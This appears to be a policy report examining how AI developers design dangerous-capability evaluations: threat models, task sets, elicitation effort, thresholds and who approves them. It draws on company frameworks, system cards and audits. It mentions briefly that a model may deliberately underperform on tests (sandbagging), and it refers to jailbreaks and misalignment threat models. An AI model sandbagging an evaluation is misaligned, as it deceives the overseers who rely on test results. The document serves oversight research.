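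Suppose 20% of people can do a task unaided and 40% can do it with help. A trial with 100 people in each group has about an 88% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 in each group, the chance is only about 28%. A sponsor testing its own training course wants to detect the difference, so it has good reason to pay for the bigger trial. A developer testing whether its model helps people with a step towards a weapon would rather find no significant difference, and the smaller trial is cheaper and far more likely to give that result.

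One remedy is to require the developer to rule out an improvement of a given size, such as 10 percentage points. Suppose that 20% of each group succeeds. Under the usual rule, the developer would pass whatever the size of the trial, because there is no significant difference between the groups. But the 95% upper bound on the model's effect is about 21 percentage points with 20 people per group and about 9 with 100 per group, so under the new rule the small trial would fail and the large one would pass. The developer would then have a reason to run the larger trial. This corrects only for sample size, however, and a large trial of the wrong task would still pass.

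The contrast between the two fields isn't perfect. Some design flaws exaggerate a programme's benefits, and sponsors may be happy to leave those in place. A sponsor that wants to abolish a programme may also welcome a finding of no effect. Some of Campbell's cases involve pressure towards low numbers. Campbell wrote that President Nixon's crackdown on crime mainly corrupted the crime figures, because police recorded fewer crimes and classified others as less serious. Campbell also mentioned rumours that schools gave tests at the start of a programme in ways that kept scores low, so that pupils would seem to improve more by the end. A tester can easily get a low score from a capable pupil or a capable model.

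Drug trials are an even closer parallel. A drug company wants to find benefits, but it also gains from finding no side effects, just as an AI developer gains from finding no dangerous capabilities. Several of the tactics House lists have counterparts among the four design choices.

| In a drug trial | In a capability evaluation |
|---|---|
| Ignoring a possible side effect | Leaving a plausible route to harm out of the threat model |
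| Choosing younger patients, who have fewer side effects | Choosing tasks on which the model is unlikely to show much ability |
| Testing a drug for long-term use over a short period | Stopping elicitation early |
| Redefining a study's goals after seeing the findings | Raising the danger threshold after seeing the score |

House's main case is Infuse, a bone-growth product made by Medtronic. Surgeons sponsored by the company published 13 trials and failed to report serious complications, including cancer, sterility and infections. House estimates that complications occurred in 10% to 50% of patients. The surgeons who omitted the complications had received a total of $62 million from Medtronic. Five other surgeons later challenged the published work.

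House notes that most drug trials are randomised and double-blind, so a sponsor can bias a trial whose methods look rigorous. House also considers these biases deliberate, but an auditor doesn't have to assume that, because a short trial will miss slow side effects whatever the sponsor's motives were. The scandal shows that careful conduct doesn't protect a study from a sponsor who chooses what to measure and report, though one case can't show how common the problem is in medicine, let alone in AI.

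The 2008 financial crisis is also a warning about relying on paid outsiders. Banks needed high ratings for securities built from risky mortgages. According to House, the rating agencies saw serious problems but knew that a bank could take its business elsewhere, and they also earned consulting fees from the same banks. They gave the securities triple-A ratings. An AI evaluator that depends on developers for income or access may face similar pressure to overlook flaws in a design.

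### When a dangerous result is good publicity

One objection to this argument is that a developer may also gain from appearing to have a powerful model. Customers often pay for the same abilities that make a model dangerous. For example, a model that finds software flaws is useful to security teams as well as criminals. Investors and potential recruits may take an alarming test result as a sign that the company is ahead, and the company may earn some credit for disclosing the result. Incentives also differ within the company, since a safety team may gain influence by finding a danger, while the product team would rather launch on time.

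An impressive score helps a developer until it triggers a delay or costly safeguards, so the most convenient result may be one just below the danger threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, stayed below the threshold even though its best attempts at some AI research tasks beat the experts'. This is no evidence that Google arranged the outcome, but it shows that high published scores can't prove that a developer set a strict threshold.

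The two motives would probably affect different design choices. A developer that only wanted to pass could put little effort into elicitation. One that also wanted to impress would put more effort into elicitation and prefer a high or vague threshold. If the developer already had the required safeguards in place, crossing the threshold would add little burden, so it would have less reason to limit elicitation or to prefer a high or vague threshold. An auditor should therefore find out what burden crossing the threshold would have placed on the company at the time before judging which way the design is likely to be biased.

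### Secrecy, adversaries and new models

Program evaluators generally favour openness. Stufflebeam advised them to involve interested people in small groups while the design was still taking shape, because people who first see a finished plan at a large meeting may well resist it. A developer can't be this open about a weapons test, because detailed tasks might help an attacker and published questions might end up in a later model's training data. The JCSEE standard on disclosure, P5, allows evaluators to withhold information where disclosure would violate legal or ethical duties. However, a developer can often explain who set a threshold, when they set it and whether they later changed it without revealing anything about how to make a weapon, so the need to keep tasks secret does not by itself justify keeping these decisions secret.

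Adversaries are a bigger problem. Program evaluators know about uncooperative subjects, and Campbell warned that administrators and clients can sabotage an evaluation that threatens their interests. But evaluators mostly want to know how a program affects its participants as a group. With misuse, the average user may matter much less than one skilled attacker who finds a route the testers missed. Recruiting a more representative sample won't solve this alone, because that attacker may be very unusual. The model may also underperform on purpose, which a training program itself can't do.

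Finally, program evaluation works best when the program is reasonably stable over time, an assumption in the Eval Forward summary of Weiss that even social programs don't always meet. AI developers release new models every few months and may change a model's tools or safeguards in between. The JCSEE took six years to develop the third edition of its standards, and even one evaluability assessment can be slow, since the assessors have to find documents and arrange interviews. Repeating this work for each model would be impractical. A developer could instead have outsiders review the design for a series of models and then record every later change to the threats, tasks, elicitation or thresholds. The reviewers could concentrate on those changes, though they would still need to check whether a new model's abilities had made the old design obsolete.

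## Who made the design choices, according to published documents

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules on who decides what in their dangerous capability evaluations. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, gives the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final word on whether the company has assessed its risks adequately. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews test results and makes a recommendation. The CEO, or someone the CEO has designated, then decides.

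Neither framework names the organisations that write the tests. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, list who wrote the chemical and biological benchmarks in three system cards from spring 2025. The cards cover OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The table below draws on all of these documents. It shows only formal authority, because such documents record nothing more. If a committee approved a threat model, an outsider still can't tell whether it rewrote the draft or accepted it with little scrutiny, or whether someone present wanted a stricter one and was overruled.

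| Choice | Who proposes it | Who approves it | What the documents leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model, Anthropic | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer, as changes to the policy | Board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Who drafted each threat model, and the alternatives |
| Threat model, OpenAI | Company staff, with outside advice | Safety Advisory Group | The group's members and any dissent |
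| Task set, Anthropic | SecureBio, FutureHouse, Deloitte, and Faculty with Anthropic (2025 tests) | No named approver since October 2024 | Who picks the tests; sample questions |
| Task set, OpenAI | SecureBio, FutureHouse, and Gryphon Scientific with OpenAI (2025 tests) | No named approver, though the Safety Advisory Group can request more tests | Who picks the tests; sample questions |
| Task set, Google DeepMind | SecureBio, FutureHouse, and Li and colleagues (2025 tests) | Google DeepMind | Sample questions; human experts' scores |
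| Elicitation, Anthropic | Internal experts | Responsible Scaling Officer oversees resources | The budget |
| Elicitation, OpenAI | Company staff | CEO or designee provides resources | The budget |
| Danger threshold, Anthropic | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer propose the wording | Board approves the wording; CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a model has crossed it | What score would count |
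| Danger threshold, OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group recommends | CEO or designee; the board can reverse the decision | Who sets the scores that count |

### Which threats are on the list

OpenAI tests new frontier models for three kinds of capability, which it calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It separately lists five subjects for research, including sandbagging and nuclear and radiological weapons.

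OpenAI drew up both lists in April 2025, along with five criteria for tracking a capability. The capability must have a plausible route to harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. The harm must amount to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be impossible to cause with older tools, such as those of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

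OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in this revision. It explained that the risks of persuasion don't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them need society-wide solutions. It said it would continue to handle them through its usage policies and investigations of influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported that AI safety and security experts disagreed about the new framework, and that some praised its clearer risk categories.

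OpenAI's reasoning is coherent, but it published the five criteria and the removal of persuasion in the same document. Readers cannot tell from the text whether OpenAI settled the criteria first and removed persuasion because it failed them, or decided to drop persuasion first and wrote criteria that would exclude it. Dated drafts would show which came first.

Five months later, Google DeepMind instead added harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. Two leading developers, assessing much the same technology in the same year, disagreed about whether this threat belonged on the list.

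OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 under a new name, harmful manipulation. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU rules, lists manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. But the new rules seem to have changed OpenAI's list of risks more than its testing. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, defines no risk tiers for it, and thinks monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing before release.

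Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 covers three threat models: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. In its February report, Anthropic called the first of these sabotage and wrote that it was concentrating on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

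Cyberattacks by people who misuse the model are not among the three, and Anthropic's policy has no threshold for them. Yet Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release earlier in 2026 because of cybersecurity concerns, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The list in a safety framework therefore doesn't cover everything a company worries about. An auditor would need to ask what rules, if any, governed decisions like the Mythos one.

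Both companies also let ease of measurement influence their lists. OpenAI makes it an explicit criterion. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. This makes practical sense, since a threshold that nobody can measure won't trigger anything, but a serious danger can stay off the list because nobody has worked out how to test for it. Similarly, within its biological and chemical category, OpenAI prioritises biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category. This could miss a model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology.

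### How often the list changes

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The policy's changelog gives the date of each change and usually a reason, which makes it one of the better public records of where design choices came from.

In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help) to a "checkpoint" that would prompt further testing. The company explained that it had chosen the threshold as a stopgap while it learned more about the threats, and no longer thought abilities at that level needed stronger safeguards. In the same policy update, it added a threshold for AI research. In March 2025 Anthropic split the AI research threshold in two and added another for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately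 resourced states.

The February 2026 version was a complete rewrite. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed under the first policy to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

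Two later revisions dealt with the automated research threshold, which Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". In one of them, in July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic attributes this substantial choice about what counts as dangerous to issues that had "come up in discussion", without naming the people who raised them.

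### The novice and the known weapon

Several companies use some version of the same threat model, in which a person with basic technical training wants to make a biological or chemical weapon that already exists. At OpenAI, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives meaningful help to "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", compared with what that person could do with 2021 tools. Anthropic's equivalent covers individuals or groups with, for example, undergraduate degrees in science or engineering.

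Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in the policies of twelve developers. Amazon refers to "a non-subject matter expert", G42 to someone with only introductory biology experience, and Google DeepMind to "low to medium resourced actors". Meta and Microsoft each describe several levels of skill. The highest level is well-resourced expert groups in Meta's policy and people with PhDs in Microsoft's. Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI don't describe the attacker for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

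The main argument for concentrating on novices is that far more people have a science degree than have the skills to make a weapon, so a model that closes that gap could create many new potential attackers. OpenAI describes the risk as an increase in the likelihood and frequency of attacks by non-state actors. An expert may not need a model's help.

OpenAI's thresholds don't cover a model that helps a trained microbiologist make a known pathogen more quickly. "High" covers novices making known weapons, while "Critical" covers experts making new ones, or a model that can carry out the whole process by itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* puts a model that gives experts minor help in the lowest of its three tiers. Anthropic has much the same gap between its threshold for people with basic training and its threshold for novel weapons.

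For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic assumes a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace the world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic puts the number of such specialists in the hundreds.

States have become less prominent in Anthropic's thresholds. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, and it rewrote the policy the same month. By April, its example of an attacker seeking novel weapons was a moderately resourced team backed by experts. In May it revised the threshold again, "to better track the threat model of concern". An auditor should want to see the discussions that led to these changes,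 because the company changed the assumed attacker soon after finding that it could no longer rule out the old threat. The new wording may still describe the danger better.

Anthropic shows more concern about skilled attackers in some of its other publications. It launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, citing sophisticated users who can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research and states that probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes. In September, Anthropic (2026) published a threat intelligence report that included cases of biological misuse, which involved scientific researchers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. The cases suggest that an evaluation built only around novices would leave out people who are already misusing models. They can't show that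 experts are the bigger danger, because Anthropic selected them for being notable and warns that they aren't typical.

Many safety assessments assume that making a weapon takes tacit knowledge, the kind of skill people pick up in a laboratory and can't easily get from text. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, challenge this with the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. One determined person working with explosives is limited evidence about viruses. But if they are right, a developer that relies on novices lacking tacit knowledge will set its danger threshold too high.

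### What follows from the assumed attacker

The choice of attacker affects the rest of the evaluation. Zhang describes the attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, equipment and infrastructure, money, and time. A developer would fix all six before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. The taxonomy began as a master's project and is an untested proposal, but it makes the consequences of choosing a particular attacker easy to see.

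For example, testers have to decide how many attempts a model gets at each task. If a model solves a hacking task on 2% of attempts, an attacker has about a 10% chance of at least one success in five attempts and about an 87% chance in 100, assuming the attempts are independent and the attacker can tell which one worked. The right number therefore depends on the attacker's time and money. Magic, a small AI developer, has an unusually specific policy, which describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Most policies use terms such as "well-resourced", which could justify either five attempts or 100.

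The number of attempts matters differently in biology. The model can produce 100 protocols in an afternoon, but a lone novice may need weeks to try one. A state laboratory could try many at once.

The relevant tasks also depend on who the attacker is. If the attacker is a novice, testers need to know whether the model can explain a procedure to a beginner and work out why an attempt failed. For an expert team, help with design matters more, and basic explanations hardly matter.

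The choice of attacker also affects security standards. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard it applies to models that could help novices, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the novice threat involves large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a method of getting round the model's refusals on almost any request) is more likely to give them that access than theft is. Google DeepMind reasons similarly in the passage Zhang quotes, arguing that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be capable of stealing it. Both arguments make sense if the attacker is a novice, but not if it is a state.

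### Who wrote the tasks

The biological tests in the three 2025 system cards came from a few organisations. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, wrote versions of a virology troubleshooting test that all three companies used. FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab, wrote LAB-Bench, a set of more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on biological research, and all three companies used parts of it. Google DeepMind also used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public benchmark.

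Other tests were less widely shared. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, worked with OpenAI on long-form questions about biological risk and on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. For Claude Opus 4, Deloitte wrote a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons, and the AI company Faculty worked with Anthropic on short computational biology tasks.

The origin of a test affects how independent it is of the developer. Where Reed and colleagues credit a test jointly to a developer and an outside firm, the developer helped make it and presumably commissioned it. With a public benchmark, the developer had no part in writing the questions, but it still decided whether to use them and which ones. For example, Google DeepMind used three parts of LAB-Bench, Anthropic used those three and a fourth on reading figures, and OpenAI used only the part on laboratory protocols, which it rewrote from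 multiple-choice to open-ended questions.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also ran the virology test in a form with one correct answer per question. After the o3 report, SecureBio published its recommended method, which requires the model to find every correct answer and is much harder. So an outside organization's name beside a test doesn't mean that the organization chose how to run it.

SecureBio's virologists probably know more about the subject than most AI companies' staff, and shared tests make models easier to compare. But if SecureBio has misjudged which laboratory problems hold attackers back, all three companies' evaluations will have the same flaw.

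The tests also fit the novice threat model only indirectly. Virologists with PhDs wrote the questions, and most novices couldn't answer them. The reasoning seems to be that a model that can answer an expert's questions could advise a novice as an expert would. OpenAI's description of its middle risk tier supports this reading because it refers to information "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts". Only trials with people can show whether a novice could follow the advice.

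Before October 2024, Anthropic's board was supposed to approve evaluations in advance. Anthropic dropped this requirement because its most accurate tests changed too often for board approval to be practical, and because predefined tests might miss new risks. It now requires an affirmative argument that a model is far enough from the threshold. This makes poor tests easier to replace, but it also removes a check against replacing tests because their results are inconvenient.

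### Who decides how hard to try

OpenAI aims to elicit as much capability from a model as the attacker in its threat model could. Its testers use the highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The company gives fine-tuning as an example of elicitation suited to a model whose weights it intends to release. This implies that testers might not fine-tune a closed model, which is reasonable only as long as nobody steals the weights. OpenAI also accepts that any single round of elicitation gives a lower bound on capability.

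Anthropic's first policy called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation and for a sixfold safety buffer between current models and the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced both with more general requirements, including that testers match the expected efforts of potential adversaries. It argued that specific methods go out of date and that the science wasn't mature enough to justify a precise buffer. It also relaxed the schedule for full assessments from every three months to every six months of accumulated improvements, or a fourfold increase in effective compute, because frequent testing had taken time that teams could have used to improve the tests.

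These criticisms of a fixed rule are fair, since 1% may be far too much for some tasks and too little for others. But an outsider with access to the accounts could have checked whether Anthropic spent 1%, while "match the adversary" can be checked only if the company has said who the adversary is and what resources that person has. Zhang says the same of the whole industry, arguing that where policies are vague about the attacker, nobody can verify that evaluations meet the goal of realism.

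Senior leaders are responsible for the budget at both companies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees whether the policy gets enough resources, and OpenAI assigns the task to the CEO or a designee. Neither framework specifies a budget in staff hours, computing time or money. None of the three 2025 system cards fully describes its elicitation methods.

### Who signs off

OpenAI defines its thresholds in words and sets test scores that suggest a model has reached them. It calls these scores "indicative thresholds" and says it chooses them before running its automated tests. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper investigation. The group doesn't have to follow the scores, because OpenAI wants a judgement based on all the evidence.

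The group has limited independence. The CEO or the CEO's designee appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can make decisions without it. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from the company's leaders. OpenAI also promises to document the reports that reach the group and the group's decisions and reasoning, which is more useful to an auditor. Much of the evidence about who prevailed may therefore exist inside the company.

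Anthropic's internal experts draft each Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes, with the internal feedback, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review and veto Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

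An outside review is required only when a model has crossed the automated AI research threshold and important information has been redacted from the public report. Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed the threshold. It also commissions a third-party review about once a year, but this covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

OpenAI's Astra model shows how far published documents can lag behind practice. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update its rules before any model reached a "Critical" threshold. On August 7, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Eleven days later it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI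 to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold.

During the same weeks, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Readers can't tell from the framework's text which account is right, because a company can reorganise the staff who design its tests without changing the policy.

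### Governments and the Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI says it decides which threats to consider using feedback, "where appropriate", from bodies including the Frontier Model Forum and the US government. It added the European Commission to the list in 2026. None of these bodies has a vote on the decision. The Forum is an association of the AI developers themselves, so its advice helps to spread good methods but isn't an outside check.

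Developers also borrow directly from each other. OpenAI acknowledges that its five criteria were informed by Meta's framework and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. As with shared test authors, two frameworks may agree only because one company read the other's.

Governments have more influence through legislation, though much of what they require started with the companies. GovAI notes that the developers' frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI's legal department now oversees updates to the framework the company wrote for California and the EU, and several company officials, including the heads of preparedness and information security, can propose changes.

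Companies have less control over how nuclear threats are evaluated. OpenAI says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so it has moved nuclear threats to its research list and plans to consult US national security officials. For chemical, biological and cyber threats, Zhang finds that governments have mostly required developers to be transparent and have not prescribed particular technical measures.

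## What evaluation reports disclose about their own design

A safety framework covers every model a developer builds. To learn how the developer tested a particular model, a reader has to turn to the system card or an outside evaluator's report. Several groups have graded these documents against lists of what readers would need to know.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) graded 20 reports that developers and outside evaluators published between 2023 and 2025, using a checklist they drew up after reading 25 papers on AI evaluation. The checklist has three general principles (justifying choices, stating assumptions and admitting limitations) and six topics: who the evaluators were, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, the integrity of the process, and review. A report got 0 on an item for no information, 1 for minimal information and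 2 for a comprehensive account.

The average across all nine items was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators tested (1.25). They scored much lower on assumptions (0.56), access and resources (0.35), and integrity (0.15), which covers how the evaluators were chosen, who paid them and what conflicts of interest they had. No report scored 2 on any of these three items. On integrity, three reports scored 1 and the other 17 scored 0. Those three mostly described contracts with the people who supplied human scores for comparison, not with the evaluators.

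Outside evaluators were no more open about integrity than developers. All seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes scored 0 on it, although they averaged slightly higher than developers' reports across the nine items (about 1.0 against 0.8). Some of the ten experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed offered innocent explanations for such omissions, such as lack of time or a belief that the technical details were enough. Of 21 regulations, standards and company policies, only eight call for disclosure about integrity and only two for disclosure about access and resources.

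These scores measure reporting alone. An evaluator that had no outside review, said so and explained why would get full marks for review.

### What system cards leave out

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a more detailed standard for question benchmarks on chemical and biological risk. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria in six groups.

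| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and route to harm; the scores that would rule the capability in or out |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | The number of questions; who wrote the answer key |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version; active safeguards; prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores; the number of runs; the uncertainty |
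| Baseline performance | 5 | Human experts' scores, or the reason for leaving them out |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion; notable disagreements |

A few of the criteria concern how the evaluation was designed. For full marks, a developer has to state whether it set its ruling-out score before or after running the test, and what part it played in writing a test with an outside firm. It also has to estimate how much time its staff had to consider the results before release. But no criterion requires a developer to say who picked the threat model or which tests the team rejected. A developer can also get full marks for admitting that it registered none of its interpretations in advance, provided it says what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

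McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report could meet their standard even if the evaluation were highly flawed. But such a report would give an outside expert enough information to notice the flaws.

Reed and colleagues, who had all worked on STREAM, applied it to the o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro system cards, which were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Two analysts graded most of the tests separately, all three researchers settled disagreements together, and the companies had a chance to object.

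Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight were fully met by at least one system card, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No card met the remaining seven, even partly. These included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what results would have falsified the conclusion.

Reports on individual tests usually fell well short of best practice. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of o3 but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. The companies also omitted different details. For example, all three used the same virology test, but Google DeepMind gave no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals. Each company could therefore improve its reports a good deal by including the details that the others already disclose.

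Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests but left out scores for human experts, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it was good enough to worry about. The results looked different when Reed and colleagues added published expert scores. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the comparison is rough for the virology test because the experts had taken a harder version.

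A missing detail doesn't prove that the developer chose badly or made no choice. OpenAI, for instance, may have had indicative thresholds for o3 that it didn't publish. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't state how it would combine the results into a verdict. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to prefer an overall judgement to a fixed rule, but they think a company could publish an indicative, non-binding set of results that would worry it.

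Reed and colleagues' sample is small, and all three companies in it wrote their system cards before STREAM existed. It also leaves out the least open developers. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) looked at eight companies in June 2025 and found no published biological risk evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Anthropic reported ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's section on biological risk also appeared to be substantially shorter than the one it had published for o1, so evidently not every release fits Reed and colleagues' impression that reporting was becoming more detailed over time.

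### From results to conclusions

A developer could publish every score without explaining why it thinks its model is safe. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, argues that developers usually leave out this explanation, especially for biological and cyber risks.

OpenAI judged that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices make known biological threats, meaning they hadn't yet crossed the threshold. It published four biology tests of o3. The model did well on one, which OpenAI described as close to saturation, and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why these results put o3 just below the threshold.

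Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't yet "consistently or completely" help with the key bottleneck stages of making a weapon. It shared results only from the six tests on which the model roughly equalled or beat experts, so its conclusion presumably rested on something else, perhaps the open-ended red-teaming that it mentioned without giving results.

OpenAI's reasoning on cyberattacks has a similar gap. The company said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, although its Deep Research system solved 70% of them, and it didn't say what success rate would be sufficient.

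In another of Stein-Perlman's examples, Anthropic said when it released Claude Sonnet 3.7 that it no longer considered its version of LAB-Bench a valid way to rule out dangerous capabilities, because the test was saturated. It later reported that the Claude 4 models scored below the threshold on this test, but didn't mention its earlier view. Anthropic may have had a good reason to start relying on the test again, or may not have relied on it at all. An outsider would need the internal record to find out.

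Stein-Perlman wants companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. This would take little work because it requires no new tests. A conclusion can still be right when a company doesn't explain it. For example, Stein-Perlman thinks Google DeepMind's cyber scores are low enough to suggest that its models lacked dangerous capabilities.

Ho and Berg also complain that outsiders have to take most of these evaluations on trust, yet they largely agree with Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. Anthropic had said only that it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, which takes little evidence to support. A developer that claims to have ruled out a danger needs much more evidence.

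### Details that could help an attacker

Some omissions have a good reason. A detailed account of a bioweapons test might give away dangerous tasks and show attackers which models are most useful. Even drawing attention to a possible method can be risky.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information into three levels, based on discussions with its member companies:

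- **Public:** the research question, general methods, the models tested, example tasks, main findings and limitations.
- **Trusted networks**, such as government agencies and selected researchers: full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, and how the testers enhanced the model.
- **Private:** specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets.

How much a report discloses can change with the results. If a test uncovers a weakness that attackers could exploit, for instance, the developer may need to withhold findings it would normally publish.

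This scheme keeps much of the design from the public, including the full threat model and most details of the elicitation. The Forum reports that many experts wanted developers to publish the elicitation details, but too few agreed to put them in the public tier. As a partial solution, a developer might publish the hours its staff spent on elicitation, or general principles such as letting the model use tools.

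Some experts also wanted more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability, because there should be less to hide and outsiders have more reason to check. This is a good argument for publishing results but a weaker one for publishing elicitation methods, which might work on a more capable model later.

Secrecy doesn't explain every gap. The Forum itself recommends publishing an example question from each benchmark with hazardous details removed, but none of the three companies in Reed and colleagues' study had done so. Ho and Berg point to a trial in which Anthropic set a threshold of five times a 25% baseline without stating the maximum possible score. Disclosing the maximum would have been of little help to a terrorist, but without it readers couldn't tell whether a score of 125% was possible.

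Government evaluators have proposed withholding less. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), writing as part of an international network of such evaluators, recommends transparency by default. It would withhold dangerous test content, methods of attacking models, and questions that might end up in training data. Even then, it wants evaluators to explain how they made and checked a dataset, and to disclose their relationship with the developer.

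For details that would be dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues propose *attestation*. The developer gives the information to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes a statement from that body in the system card. A grader then doesn't penalise the developer for the omission. The same approach could protect a threshold from later changes. The developer would send its planned interpretation to the institute before testing, and the institute could later confirm what the plan was and when it arrived.

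The value of an attestation depends on what the outside body checked. Reed and colleagues suggest that the body should verify that the elicitation followed best practices. Readers would learn far more from that than from confirmation that it had received some documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar range for outsiders who work inside a company, from publishing nothing, to stating only that a review took place, to publishing a detailed report. Under one of its proposals, the developer has a limited time to correct errors and request redactions, while the evaluators keep editorial control. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators, but they would know that the developer hadn't written the conclusions.

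### Gaps in safety frameworks

The secrecy argument is weaker for safety frameworks, which don't contain test questions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

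A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on each criterion would score 54%. Room for improvement was greatest in governance, where this combined score was 75% and the median was 20%. Governance includes who makes decisions and who checks them. Companies can borrow these arrangements from older industries, so the immaturity of evaluation science hardly justifies leaving them out.

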